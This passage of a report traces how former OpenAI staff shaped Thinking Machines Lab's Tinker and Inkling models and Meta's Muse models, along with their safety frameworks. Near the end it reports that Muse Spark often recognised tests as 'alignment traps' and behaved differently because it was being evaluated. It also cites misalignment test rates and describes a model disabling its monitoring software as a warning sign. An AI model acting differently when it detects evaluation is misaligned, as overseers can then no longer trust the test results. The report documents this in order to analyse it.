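About 20 former OpenAI employees joined the lab at the start. The Next Web counts 42 founding members, so nearly half came from OpenAI if the two counts are comparable. All six co-founders had worked there, though several had developed their skills elsewhere. Barret Zoph, for example, spent six years as a research scientist at Google before becoming a vice-president of research at OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*.

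| Co-founder | Earlier work | Left for |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Led technology at OpenAI, including ChatGPT and DALL·E | |
| John Schulman | Co-founded OpenAI and developed its main reinforcement learning algorithm | |
| Barret Zoph | Researched large models at Google, then led post-training at OpenAI | OpenAI, January 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Studied how AI could learn to train other AI at Google, then worked on ChatGPT | OpenAI, January 2026 |
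| Lilian Weng | Headed safety systems at OpenAI | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Built machine-learning systems at Facebook, then worked at OpenAI | Meta, late 2025 |

Schulman took the least direct route to Thinking Machines Lab. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017), on which he was lead author, introduced PPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning. Earlier algorithms could ruin a model by changing it too much after one unrepresentative batch of trials. PPO limits how much each update can change the model's behavior. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT from human feedback.

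After Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, Schulman became the scientific lead of OpenAI's alignment work, its research on making AI systems do what people intend. Three months later he left for Anthropic. He wrote that he was leaving to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research, not because OpenAI had failed to support alignment work. He stayed there for about five months before joining Murati as chief scientist.

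Anthropic was already using PPO, Schulman's best-known technique, in 2022, two years before he joined. What he took from Anthropic is less clear. In five months there, he could have learned which projects the company thought were promising, and such knowledge is rarely published. Anyone could read about the Anthropic work that Thinking Machines Lab has publicly credited, and some of it dates from more than a year after he left.

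### Tinker

The company's first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to do better at a particular job. Crouse (2025) reported in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* that Tinker opened as a private beta on October 1, 2025, and was initially free.

With Tinker, a customer picks an open-weight model, supplies the data and writes the training loop, the code that controls which examples the model sees, how its answers are scored and when it is updated. Thinking Machines Lab runs the job on its own machines. To keep costs down, Tinker trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

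Zoph and Schulman had worked on post-training at OpenAI, so they clearly brought the skill behind Tinker with them, but they used it in a new way. OpenAI also sells fine-tuning, but mostly of its own closed models and with a fixed set of methods, whereas Tinker's customers can choose their own methods and take the results with them.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that some of them had been frustrated by the lack of clarity about products, though the problem had eased by January 2026. Tinker was still the company's only product then.

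### Inkling

On July 15, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model that takes in text, images and audio and produces text. The company's announcement, *Inkling* (2026), gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and its training data as 45 trillion tokens.

The gap between the two parameter counts comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Most of Inkling's layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. Inkling therefore uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size.

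Thinking Machines Lab conceded that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 29.7% without tools, compared with 40.1% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Thinking Machines Lab was therefore at best barely a frontier developer, and some of the difference between its conduct and OpenAI's may be because its models were less dangerous.

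### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Chatbots often guess when they don't know something, partly because training tends to reward a confident answer more than an admission of ignorance. The company tried to correct this in Inkling with reinforcement learning, using automated graders to score the answers.

When Inkling answers a complicated question, the first grader compares the answer with a checklist of points a good answer should contain. Used alone, this grader encourages padding, because a model can add plausible facts that may match the list. A second grader therefore searches the web for evidence on each factual claim and penalizes claims the evidence doesn't support.

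A hypothetical example shows why both are useful. Suppose a careful answer covers three of the checklist's five points and contains no errors, while a padded answer covers all five but includes four false claims. On the checklist alone, the padded answer scores higher, five to three. Subtracting one point for each false claim lowers its score to one, so the careful answer scores higher.

These graders still don't teach a model how sure it should be before it answers. For that, Thinking Machines Lab added a large set of short factual questions on which answering pays off only if the model is likely to be right. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

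p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points. The company doesn't give its actual penalty, but the formula works for any value.

The company reported that its two graders made answers more helpful while cutting false claims, but gave no figures isolating their effect. In independent tests, however, Inkling-Small, a lighter first-generation model that went through the same post-training, guessed on 61% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The rate for its successor, Inkling 2 Small, was 27%. The newer model improved mainly by attempting fewer questions, 53% instead of 77%. Its share of correct answers across all questions was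 only slightly higher, at 34% instead of 32%.

This is one of the clearest links between a founder's earlier work and the company's products. In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, while still at OpenAI, Schulman argued that models make things up partly because their training teaches them to guess. He proposed using reinforcement learning to reward them for expressing doubt. The lecture was public, so any rival could have tried the idea. Schulman's contribution was smaller than supplying a secret, but his presence probably made the idea a priority at Thinking Machines Lab.

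### Where the rest of Inkling came from

Much of Inkling has no special connection to OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab said that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, though the company had its own expert in such designs, at least until January. Zoph had helped develop a well-known one at Google in 2021.

Post-training began with examples generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers who had helped train ChatGPT could hardly have brought OpenAI's training examples with them, since those would be trade secrets. Public models gave them a legal substitute.

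This first stage used only a small part of the computing power for post-training. Most of that power went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling attempted tasks more than 30 million times. Its scores on reasoning tests rose by roughly the same amount each time the training doubled. The team also trained it to adjust how long it thinks, by stating an effort level in its instructions and varying the penalty for each token. OpenAI's reasoning models already offered a similar setting.

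The researcher Sebastian Raschka examined Inkling's published code and found some features he had seen less often elsewhere, including an unusual way of tracking word order and extra steps that mix information from neighboring tokens. He noted that the company hadn't published experiments showing how much the extra steps help. Still, the features suggest that its researchers made their own choices and didn't simply rebuild what they had used before.

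Reinforcement learning is the part of Inkling that most resembles the founders' work at OpenAI, but DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models a month before Murati announced her company. A capable team without anyone from OpenAI could have assembled most of Inkling from public sources, though it would have needed good judgment about what to copy and perhaps more failed attempts.

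### Open weights and customization

OpenAI stopped releasing the parameters of its main models after GPT-2. In July 2025, just after OpenAI had delayed an open-weight model, Murati promised a product with a significant open-source component, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI released the delayed model, gpt-oss, that August, so the two companies differ mainly in how much they emphasize openness.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives two main reasons for openness. The first is that people who do a job know best what an AI system should do for them, so they should be able to shape it directly. The second is that without strong open models, only a few labs could end up knowing how to train AI, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. OpenAI's founders made a similar case in 2015 when they said AI should be spread broadly. In that sense, Murati and Schulman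 were returning to an early OpenAI idea that the company had mostly given up.

They also had a commercial reason. A company without the best model has little chance of beating OpenAI at selling general-purpose chatbots, but it can appeal to businesses that want to adapt a model to their own work. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that companies want AI they can customize, not just rent. Few companies will run Inkling themselves, since even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. Many will presumably pay to use it through Tinker.

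### The model card and its tests

Thinking Machines Lab published a model card on the day it released Inkling, which xAI did not do for Grok 4. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model flatters or manipulates users or supports delusions. Thinking Machines Lab also tested whether Inkling would help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and looked for signs that it might deceive people or sabotage their work. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

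However, the card gives numbers for only two safety tests. One of them, FORTRESS, mixes harmful requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar.

| Model | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
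| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

The company said that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of the open-weight models it compared on this test. Inkling did score highest, but it led Nvidia's model by only 0.4 points. Every model in the comparison scored at least 98% on the other test, StrongREJECT, which uses plainly harmful requests.

Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to get dangerous scientific and cyber knowledge out of it, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The card describes their work only in general terms. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Its length is a little surprising, since OpenAI's former head of safety systems co-founded the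 company. She may have brought the habit of testing models and publishing a card, but not the large staff needed to write a long one.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, so Thinking Machines Lab trained versions of Inkling to comply with such requests and measured how much they could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. These versions were no more helpful than other open models. The company credited OpenAI for the framework behind this kind of test, which OpenAI published in August 2025 alongside gpt-oss. All six of Thinking Machines Lab's co-founders had left OpenAI by then, so the practice most likely reached the company through a paper rather than through its founders.

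Legal duties could also explain some of the testing. California's reporting law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Inkling used about 1.1 × 10^25, or a ninth of that threshold, according to a standard estimate that multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. But the European Union presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risks and requires their developers to test them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) gives the date Inkling entered "the Union market", so the company clearly had European rules in mind. The card is therefore better evidence of a norm than a card published under California's law would be, but it isn't purely voluntary.

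### Staged access and GPT-2

In the same post on open weights, the company proposed a staged release for more dangerous models. It would first let selected security teams use a model so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it might never release the weights.

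OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile it shared larger versions with outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse. By November it had found no strong evidence of any.

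Murati, Schulman and Weng all worked at OpenAI that year. But it was Axios that made the comparison with GPT-2, suggesting that Murati's strategy could follow the same case-by-case logic. In its proposal, Thinking Machines Lab cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, and the practice of telling software makers about a flaw before announcing it. The proposal does not mention GPT-2.

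OpenAI released a larger GPT-2 at each stage, and nobody could take back a version once it was public. Thinking Machines Lab would instead give people increasing control over the same model, and could cut off access at any point before it released the weights. Its plan to let each release inform the next is closer to iterative deployment, the strategy OpenAI adopted after GPT-2. The founders' experience in 2019 may have influenced the plan, but the idea could also have come from elsewhere, since many researchers outside OpenAI now recommend staged access for open models.

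A bigger problem with the proposal is that Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling mainly by whether it added to the risk from models that people could already download. If every developer does this, each release can look harmless next to the last one while the overall danger keeps rising. The company accepted that this comparison isn't sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. It promised a more detailed framework later, but didn't say what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would make it stop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks at least list the dangerous capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards.

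The plan had its first real test on November 5, 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, available at first only through Tinker. The company cited its staged-access proposal and said it intended to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Artificial Analysis scored the model 31 on its Intelligence Index, 18 points above Inkling-Small, and expected it to be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the weights were released.

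The company held the weights back, as it had said it would, but customers could already use and fine-tune the model while outside testers were still working on it. The company also named a release week before the test results were in, which suggests that it expected good results. OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a far weaker model than any in use today, for nine months.

On November 20 the company released a much smaller open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, which passes each token through some of its layers three times. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model card reports a study of whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down. The study is sensible because a model that does more of its reasoning internally may write less of it down.

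### The exits

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave. He went to Meta, which was then offering AI researchers very high pay. The larger loss came on January 14, 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI.

The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about his conduct and that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. Neither company has published evidence to settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can dismiss someone who was already planning to leave.

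At least two more researchers were leaving by the next day, one of them for OpenAI. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman thought money explained most of the departures, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. Kahn and Goldman noted that the three men would work under Simo rather than OpenAI's head of research, which could mean the men wanted to build products.

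By May, 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to The Next Web. Weng left in July, two weeks after Inkling came out. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and had felt guilty about resting while her colleagues hurried to finish the model. She had considered a narrower role at the company but decided against it. She went to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Axios counted her as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, with Murati and Schulman remaining.

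Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone left over safety. Weng, the person most likely to have brought the norm of staged access to the company, announced her exit two days before the date of Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). The company published its staged-access proposal after that release and applied it to Inkling 2 Small in November. She may have helped write the policy before she left, but her colleagues kept applying it, so it had probably become the company's own practice by then.

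### When researchers go back

A return hire is someone who leaves a lab for a rival and later goes back. Most thinking about spin-offs assumes that knowledge moves from the parent to the spin-off, and an outsider can try to allow for this by subtracting what the founders brought with them. Return hires also carry knowledge back to the parent, so the outsider can no longer treat the parent's conduct as a baseline unaffected by the spin-off.

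Suppose OpenAI scores 7 out of 10 for safety practice, and a returning researcher raises the score to 8 by introducing a test she developed at Thinking Machines Lab. An outsider comparing the two companies would credit OpenAI with the extra point, although the test came from its rival. If both companies now use the test, they will also look more alike, and the outsider may conclude that any AI developer would have adopted it.

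It is hard to say how much knowledge the departing researchers brought back to OpenAI. When Weng left, her company had just shown Inkling writing, running and checking a job on Tinker that retrained Inkling never to use the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes. This is a toy version of the problem she went to OpenAI to work on, and she would have known which parts of it were difficult. But OpenAI had far more resources for the same research and might have learned little from her. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had spent about a year at a company whose customers were fine-tuning many different models, and OpenAI's product teams could use that experience.

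If knowledge mostly stays with the recruit, as Singh and Agrawal found, each return to OpenAI could also widen the gap between the companies' abilities, regardless of how either is run. Comparing them early would avoid some of this effect, but Thinking Machines Lab released no model of its own until July 2026. By then, three of the people who might have shaped the model were back at OpenAI and a fourth was about to follow.

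### The latest funding round

Investors put about $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released anything. They must have been investing in its people. Employees who leave a well-known lab take their reputation with them as well as their knowledge, and that reputation can attract money and staff even if the new firm never uses the old firm's methods.

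The company remained valuable after the exits. In 2026 it was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with its existing investor Accel likely to lead, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. By September the amount under discussion had grown to between $5 billion and $6 billion, and Nvidia would supply about half, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. In early November the company was still preparing a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation, and a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, published on the Russian business site rb.ru. The $40 billion valuation is lower than the $50 billion that Bloomberg had reported under discussion a year earlier, before Zoph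 and the others went back to OpenAI, but more than three times the valuation at which investors bought in when all six co-founders were still there.

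## Meta's recruitment from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each began as a small group of founders. Meta had been publishing AI research for more than a decade before it started recruiting heavily from OpenAI in 2025. It had its own family of models, called Llama, and an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. But Llama 4 disappointed when it came out in April 2025. Meta had also lost key Llama researchers to competitors, Fortune (2025) reported.

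Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spent heavily to catch up with rival AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. On June 30 Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which would take over all of the company's work on large models. Daniel Gross of Safe Superintelligence joined Meta around the same time.

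### Who joined

Zuckerberg's memo, which Fortune published in full, introduced eleven other recruits. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame.

| Recruit | Came from | Work that Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Early reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models |
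| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and several GPT-4 models |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3-mini and o3 |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining and reasoning for Gemini |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training and reasoning for Gemini |
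| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running finished models efficiently |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya |

He was showing off his new staff, so he probably described their work generously. He didn't mention safety.

Sorting people by their last employer also exaggerates OpenAI's part in training them. Chang, Yu and Schalkwyk had all worked at Google, as had Rae and Sun, making five of the eleven. Pobar was returning to Meta, where he had spent 11 years before he went to Anthropic.

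Counts for later months are less reliable. When Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist on July 25, Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that more than a dozen former OpenAI staff had joined in two months. A month later, *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reported up to ten. NDTV covered an unconfirmed list of 44 names, supposedly leaked by an employee, on which 40% came from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI. OpenAI is the largest source in all of these counts.

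*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) lists six more recruits from OpenAI. Three are researchers (Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun), and the other three worked on OpenAI's computing supply. Meta also hired four of Thinking Machines Lab's founding members, including Andrew Tulloch.

Ganco found that complex knowledge spreads poorly to rivals through hiring. Meta partly got around this by hiring people who knew different parts of the work, from preparing data to running finished models. It also separated the core team from the rest of the company. According to The Decoder, the team worked almost entirely in isolation and reported directly to Zuckerberg. This was more like creating a spin-off inside a large company than ordinary recruitment, so the recruits should have found it easier to bring their old methods with them.

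### Pay and early exits

Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He had a reason to stress the money, since he was trying to keep more people from leaving. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he told employees in a memo that Semafor quoted. One researcher who left OpenAI for Meta denied getting a $100 million bonus, according to Wccftech, which also reported $200 million for the head of Apple's foundation models team. Kan and colleagues mention packages worth several hundred million dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. These figures are hard to compare because some are signing bonuses and others are whole pay packages, which are usually spread over several years.

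By late August, reporters were writing about departures from Meta. Its spokesperson acknowledged that Ethan Knight, a researcher, had left the core team, but said that Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had never started work there. Chaya Nayak, who directed product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI, but she wasn't a new recruit. A year later, Axios reported that several of Meta's prized hires had left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. One of the three computing recruits had also quit by July 2026, over what Kan and colleagues call culture problems. Most of the people Zuckerberg introduced in June 2025 don't appear in these accounts.

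### How a reasoning model learns

The recruits from OpenAI were best known for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Because what a model has written becomes part of its input, it can split a hard problem into small steps, build on its own results, and correct earlier mistakes. Users could get some of this behavior from older models by asking them to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to do it well without that prompt.

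Developers train such models mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks the final answers. OpenAI hasn't published its algorithm, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025, which Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explains. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

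advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, so it is 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. DeepSeek's method then rescales these numbers and adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts a little more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. PPO, John Schulman's algorithm, normally uses a second neural network to estimate what reward to expect. DeepSeek saved computing power by using the average instead.

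Nobody has to mark the individual steps. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result, become more common. But if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a constant supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

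OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. That October, Ren and two colleagues gave a talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), about how the model breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its errors. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) described the training in one sentence, as large-scale reinforcement learning to reason with a chain of thought.

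OpenAI didn't release o1's training problems or the details of its algorithm. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* pointed out, which made it much harder for rivals to train their own models on that reasoning. Interconnects' *RL backlog* estimates that OpenAI spent about 18 months getting the first data for o1.

Even so, a rival published a working method about four months after o1 came out. This fits Ilya Sutskever's remark that a demonstration shows other companies that something different is possible. The central idea was public by the time Meta's recruits arrived, but they may still have known which problems were worth training on, how to keep a long training run stable, and what OpenAI had tried without success.

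OpenAI listed 21 people, including Sutskever, as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research. Five of them (Bansal, Chung, Ren, Wei and Zhao) went to Meta. None of the seven people OpenAI named as leaders of the research is among the recruits identified here.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta trained Llama 4 without explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Raschka thinks this may explain its muted reception. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, another model without such training, also got a lukewarm response. VentureBeat reported that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test results for Llama 4 and that Meta denied it. Meta also kept postponing Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Meta still had no reasoning model when Zuckerberg wrote his memo, five months after DeepSeek published its method.

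The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and kept its trained parameters private, unlike Llama's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes rebuilding the company's pretraining over the previous nine months, which puts the start in July 2025, just after the recruits arrived. Meta's researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them, and concluded that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

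They then added large-scale reinforcement learning. Meta noted that such training often becomes unstable but reported smooth gains from its own. It tracked how often the model solved a task on the first try and how often it solved it at least once in 16 tries. If only the first number rises, the model may just be getting more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Both rose on the training tasks, and accuracy also improved on tasks the model hadn't seen.

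Meta's training also rewarded correct answers but penalized longer thinking. For example, if a correct answer earned one point and the penalty were 0.1 points per thousand tokens, a correct answer reached in 6,000 tokens would earn 0.4 points, while one reached in 2,000 would earn 0.8. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, Muse Spark first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with much less text, and then began to write more again and improved further. By 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had used a similar penalty for Inkling.

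Outside assessments of the results were mixed. Kan and colleagues found that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. They briefly tried its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, before its release in July. They judged it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for general agent work but didn't plan to use it themselves.

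In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Artificial Analysis scored the ordinary version at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 31 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small. Sixteen months after Zuckerberg said he hoped to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", Meta had recovered from Llama 4 but was still well behind the leaders.

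### Weighing the recruits against the money

Meta expected capital spending of $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centers, up from $28 billion in 2023. If all eleven people in the memo had received $100 million each, the total would have been $1.1 billion, less than 2% of that budget. Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had promised hundreds of billions for data centers in the longer run.

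By July 2026 Meta was building five computing sites of at least a gigawatt each, according to Kan and colleagues. They projected that it would have more AI computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, though Meta would use a good part of it to recommend posts and generate advertisements. They expected the sites meant for the new division alone to give Meta a training capacity comparable with that of either lab.

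Meta was also spending heavily on training tasks. In May it assigned about 3,000 engineers to create them full time, and it began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to make the tasks realistic. At 40 hours a week, 3,000 people would work about 1.56 million hours a quarter, roughly 60% of the expert hours logged in the second quarter by Mercor, one of the largest sellers of this kind of data. Meta's rivals already did this, and staff at Anthropic had been writing coding tasks for more than a year, but the scale of Meta's effort was unusual.

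With so much money, Meta could probably have built a reasoning model without anyone from OpenAI. The method was public, and Rae and Sun had worked on reasoning for Google's Gemini. Rae had also led Chinchilla, the DeepMind project that corrected OpenAI's early advice on how much data a model needs. Meta's better pretraining may therefore have come more from Google's expertise than from OpenAI's. The strong Chinese models are further evidence that a company could reach Muse Spark's level without hiring many of o1's researchers.

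But Llama 4 fell short even though Meta was already one of the world's biggest buyers of AI hardware in early 2025 and had managers who could read DeepSeek's paper. Song, Almeida and Wu's study of engineers suggests that firms learn most from recruits whose expertise is far from their own, and Meta was weakest in reasoning. The recruits probably saved Meta some months and some failed training runs. Nobody outside the company can say how many, because Meta changed its leaders, organization, data and staff in the same summer.

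### Meta's safety rules before and after

Meta had a safety framework before it hired any of these people. It linked the version dated February 3, 2025, to promises that it, like xAI, had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (Meta, 2025). In April 2026, Meta replaced that framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it published on the day it released Muse Spark.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
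|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk |
| Published evidence | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

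Meta uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for early signs, such as a model behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested, or disabling the software that monitors it.

Meta changed "stop development" to "develop with mitigations", which is a smaller retreat in practice than it sounds. Meta could already resume work under the old rules once it had found adequate safeguards, and it may now continue only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. Still, the old rules required staff to pause while they investigated, and managers now have more room to argue that they have already done enough.

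Other changes made the rules stricter. The 2025 framework reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had imagined. The 2026 version also applies that level if merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to one. Both versions cover only harms that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, but the new one doesn't count general-purpose AI among those tools. So Meta can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's model is just as dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab made a similar comparison when it judged Inkling.

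Meta has continued to publish the new reports, with one for Muse Spark in April, another for its multi-agent reasoning mode in June, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. The July report runs to more than 100 pages, far longer than Inkling's card. In it, Meta conceded that, without safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 might give substantial help with a catastrophic chemical, biological or cyber attack. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

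Muse Spark's rate of bad behavior on Agentic Misalignment, a test Anthropic published in 2025, was 47.7%. Muse Spark 1.1's was 1.1%, which is among the results that look almost too good. Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark shortly before its release, found that it recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. It frequently identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Meta's follow-up found early evidence that this awareness might change the model's behavior on a few alignment tests. The company decided not to delay the release because of this, although its new framework treats such awareness as a possible step towards losing control.

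### Who led the safety work

Wang oversees the whole process, and Meta's *Alexandr Wang* lists Scale AI as his only previous company. Summer Yue, who directs superintelligence alignment and safety research according to Fortune (2026), joined Meta in the same deal, Dataconomy reported. Kan and colleagues add that Meta took the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that staff also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which Scale researchers had developed with academics.

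Meta's preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and AI security teams wrote the July report, with Nathaniel Li as the contact. Li was lead author on the 2024 paper that introduced WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge that xAI also adopted. His co-authors included Yue, Wang and xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks. A small group of people connected to Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety therefore influenced how both xAI and Meta test their models, without anyone having to move there from OpenAI or Anthropic.

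In June 2026 Meta again recruited from outside OpenAI and Anthropic. It hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three co-founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

The recruits from OpenAI may have influenced one of Meta's safety techniques. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes turning the company's safety guidelines into principles and teaching Muse Spark the reasons behind them, so that it could handle cases the rules didn't cover. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety policies before answering a risky request, and Ren, Wei and Chung helped write OpenAI's December 2024 paper on that method. Meta adopted something similar after they joined. But Meta didn't say who had suggested it, its researchers could have read the paper, and Anthropic had been training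 models on written principles since 2022.

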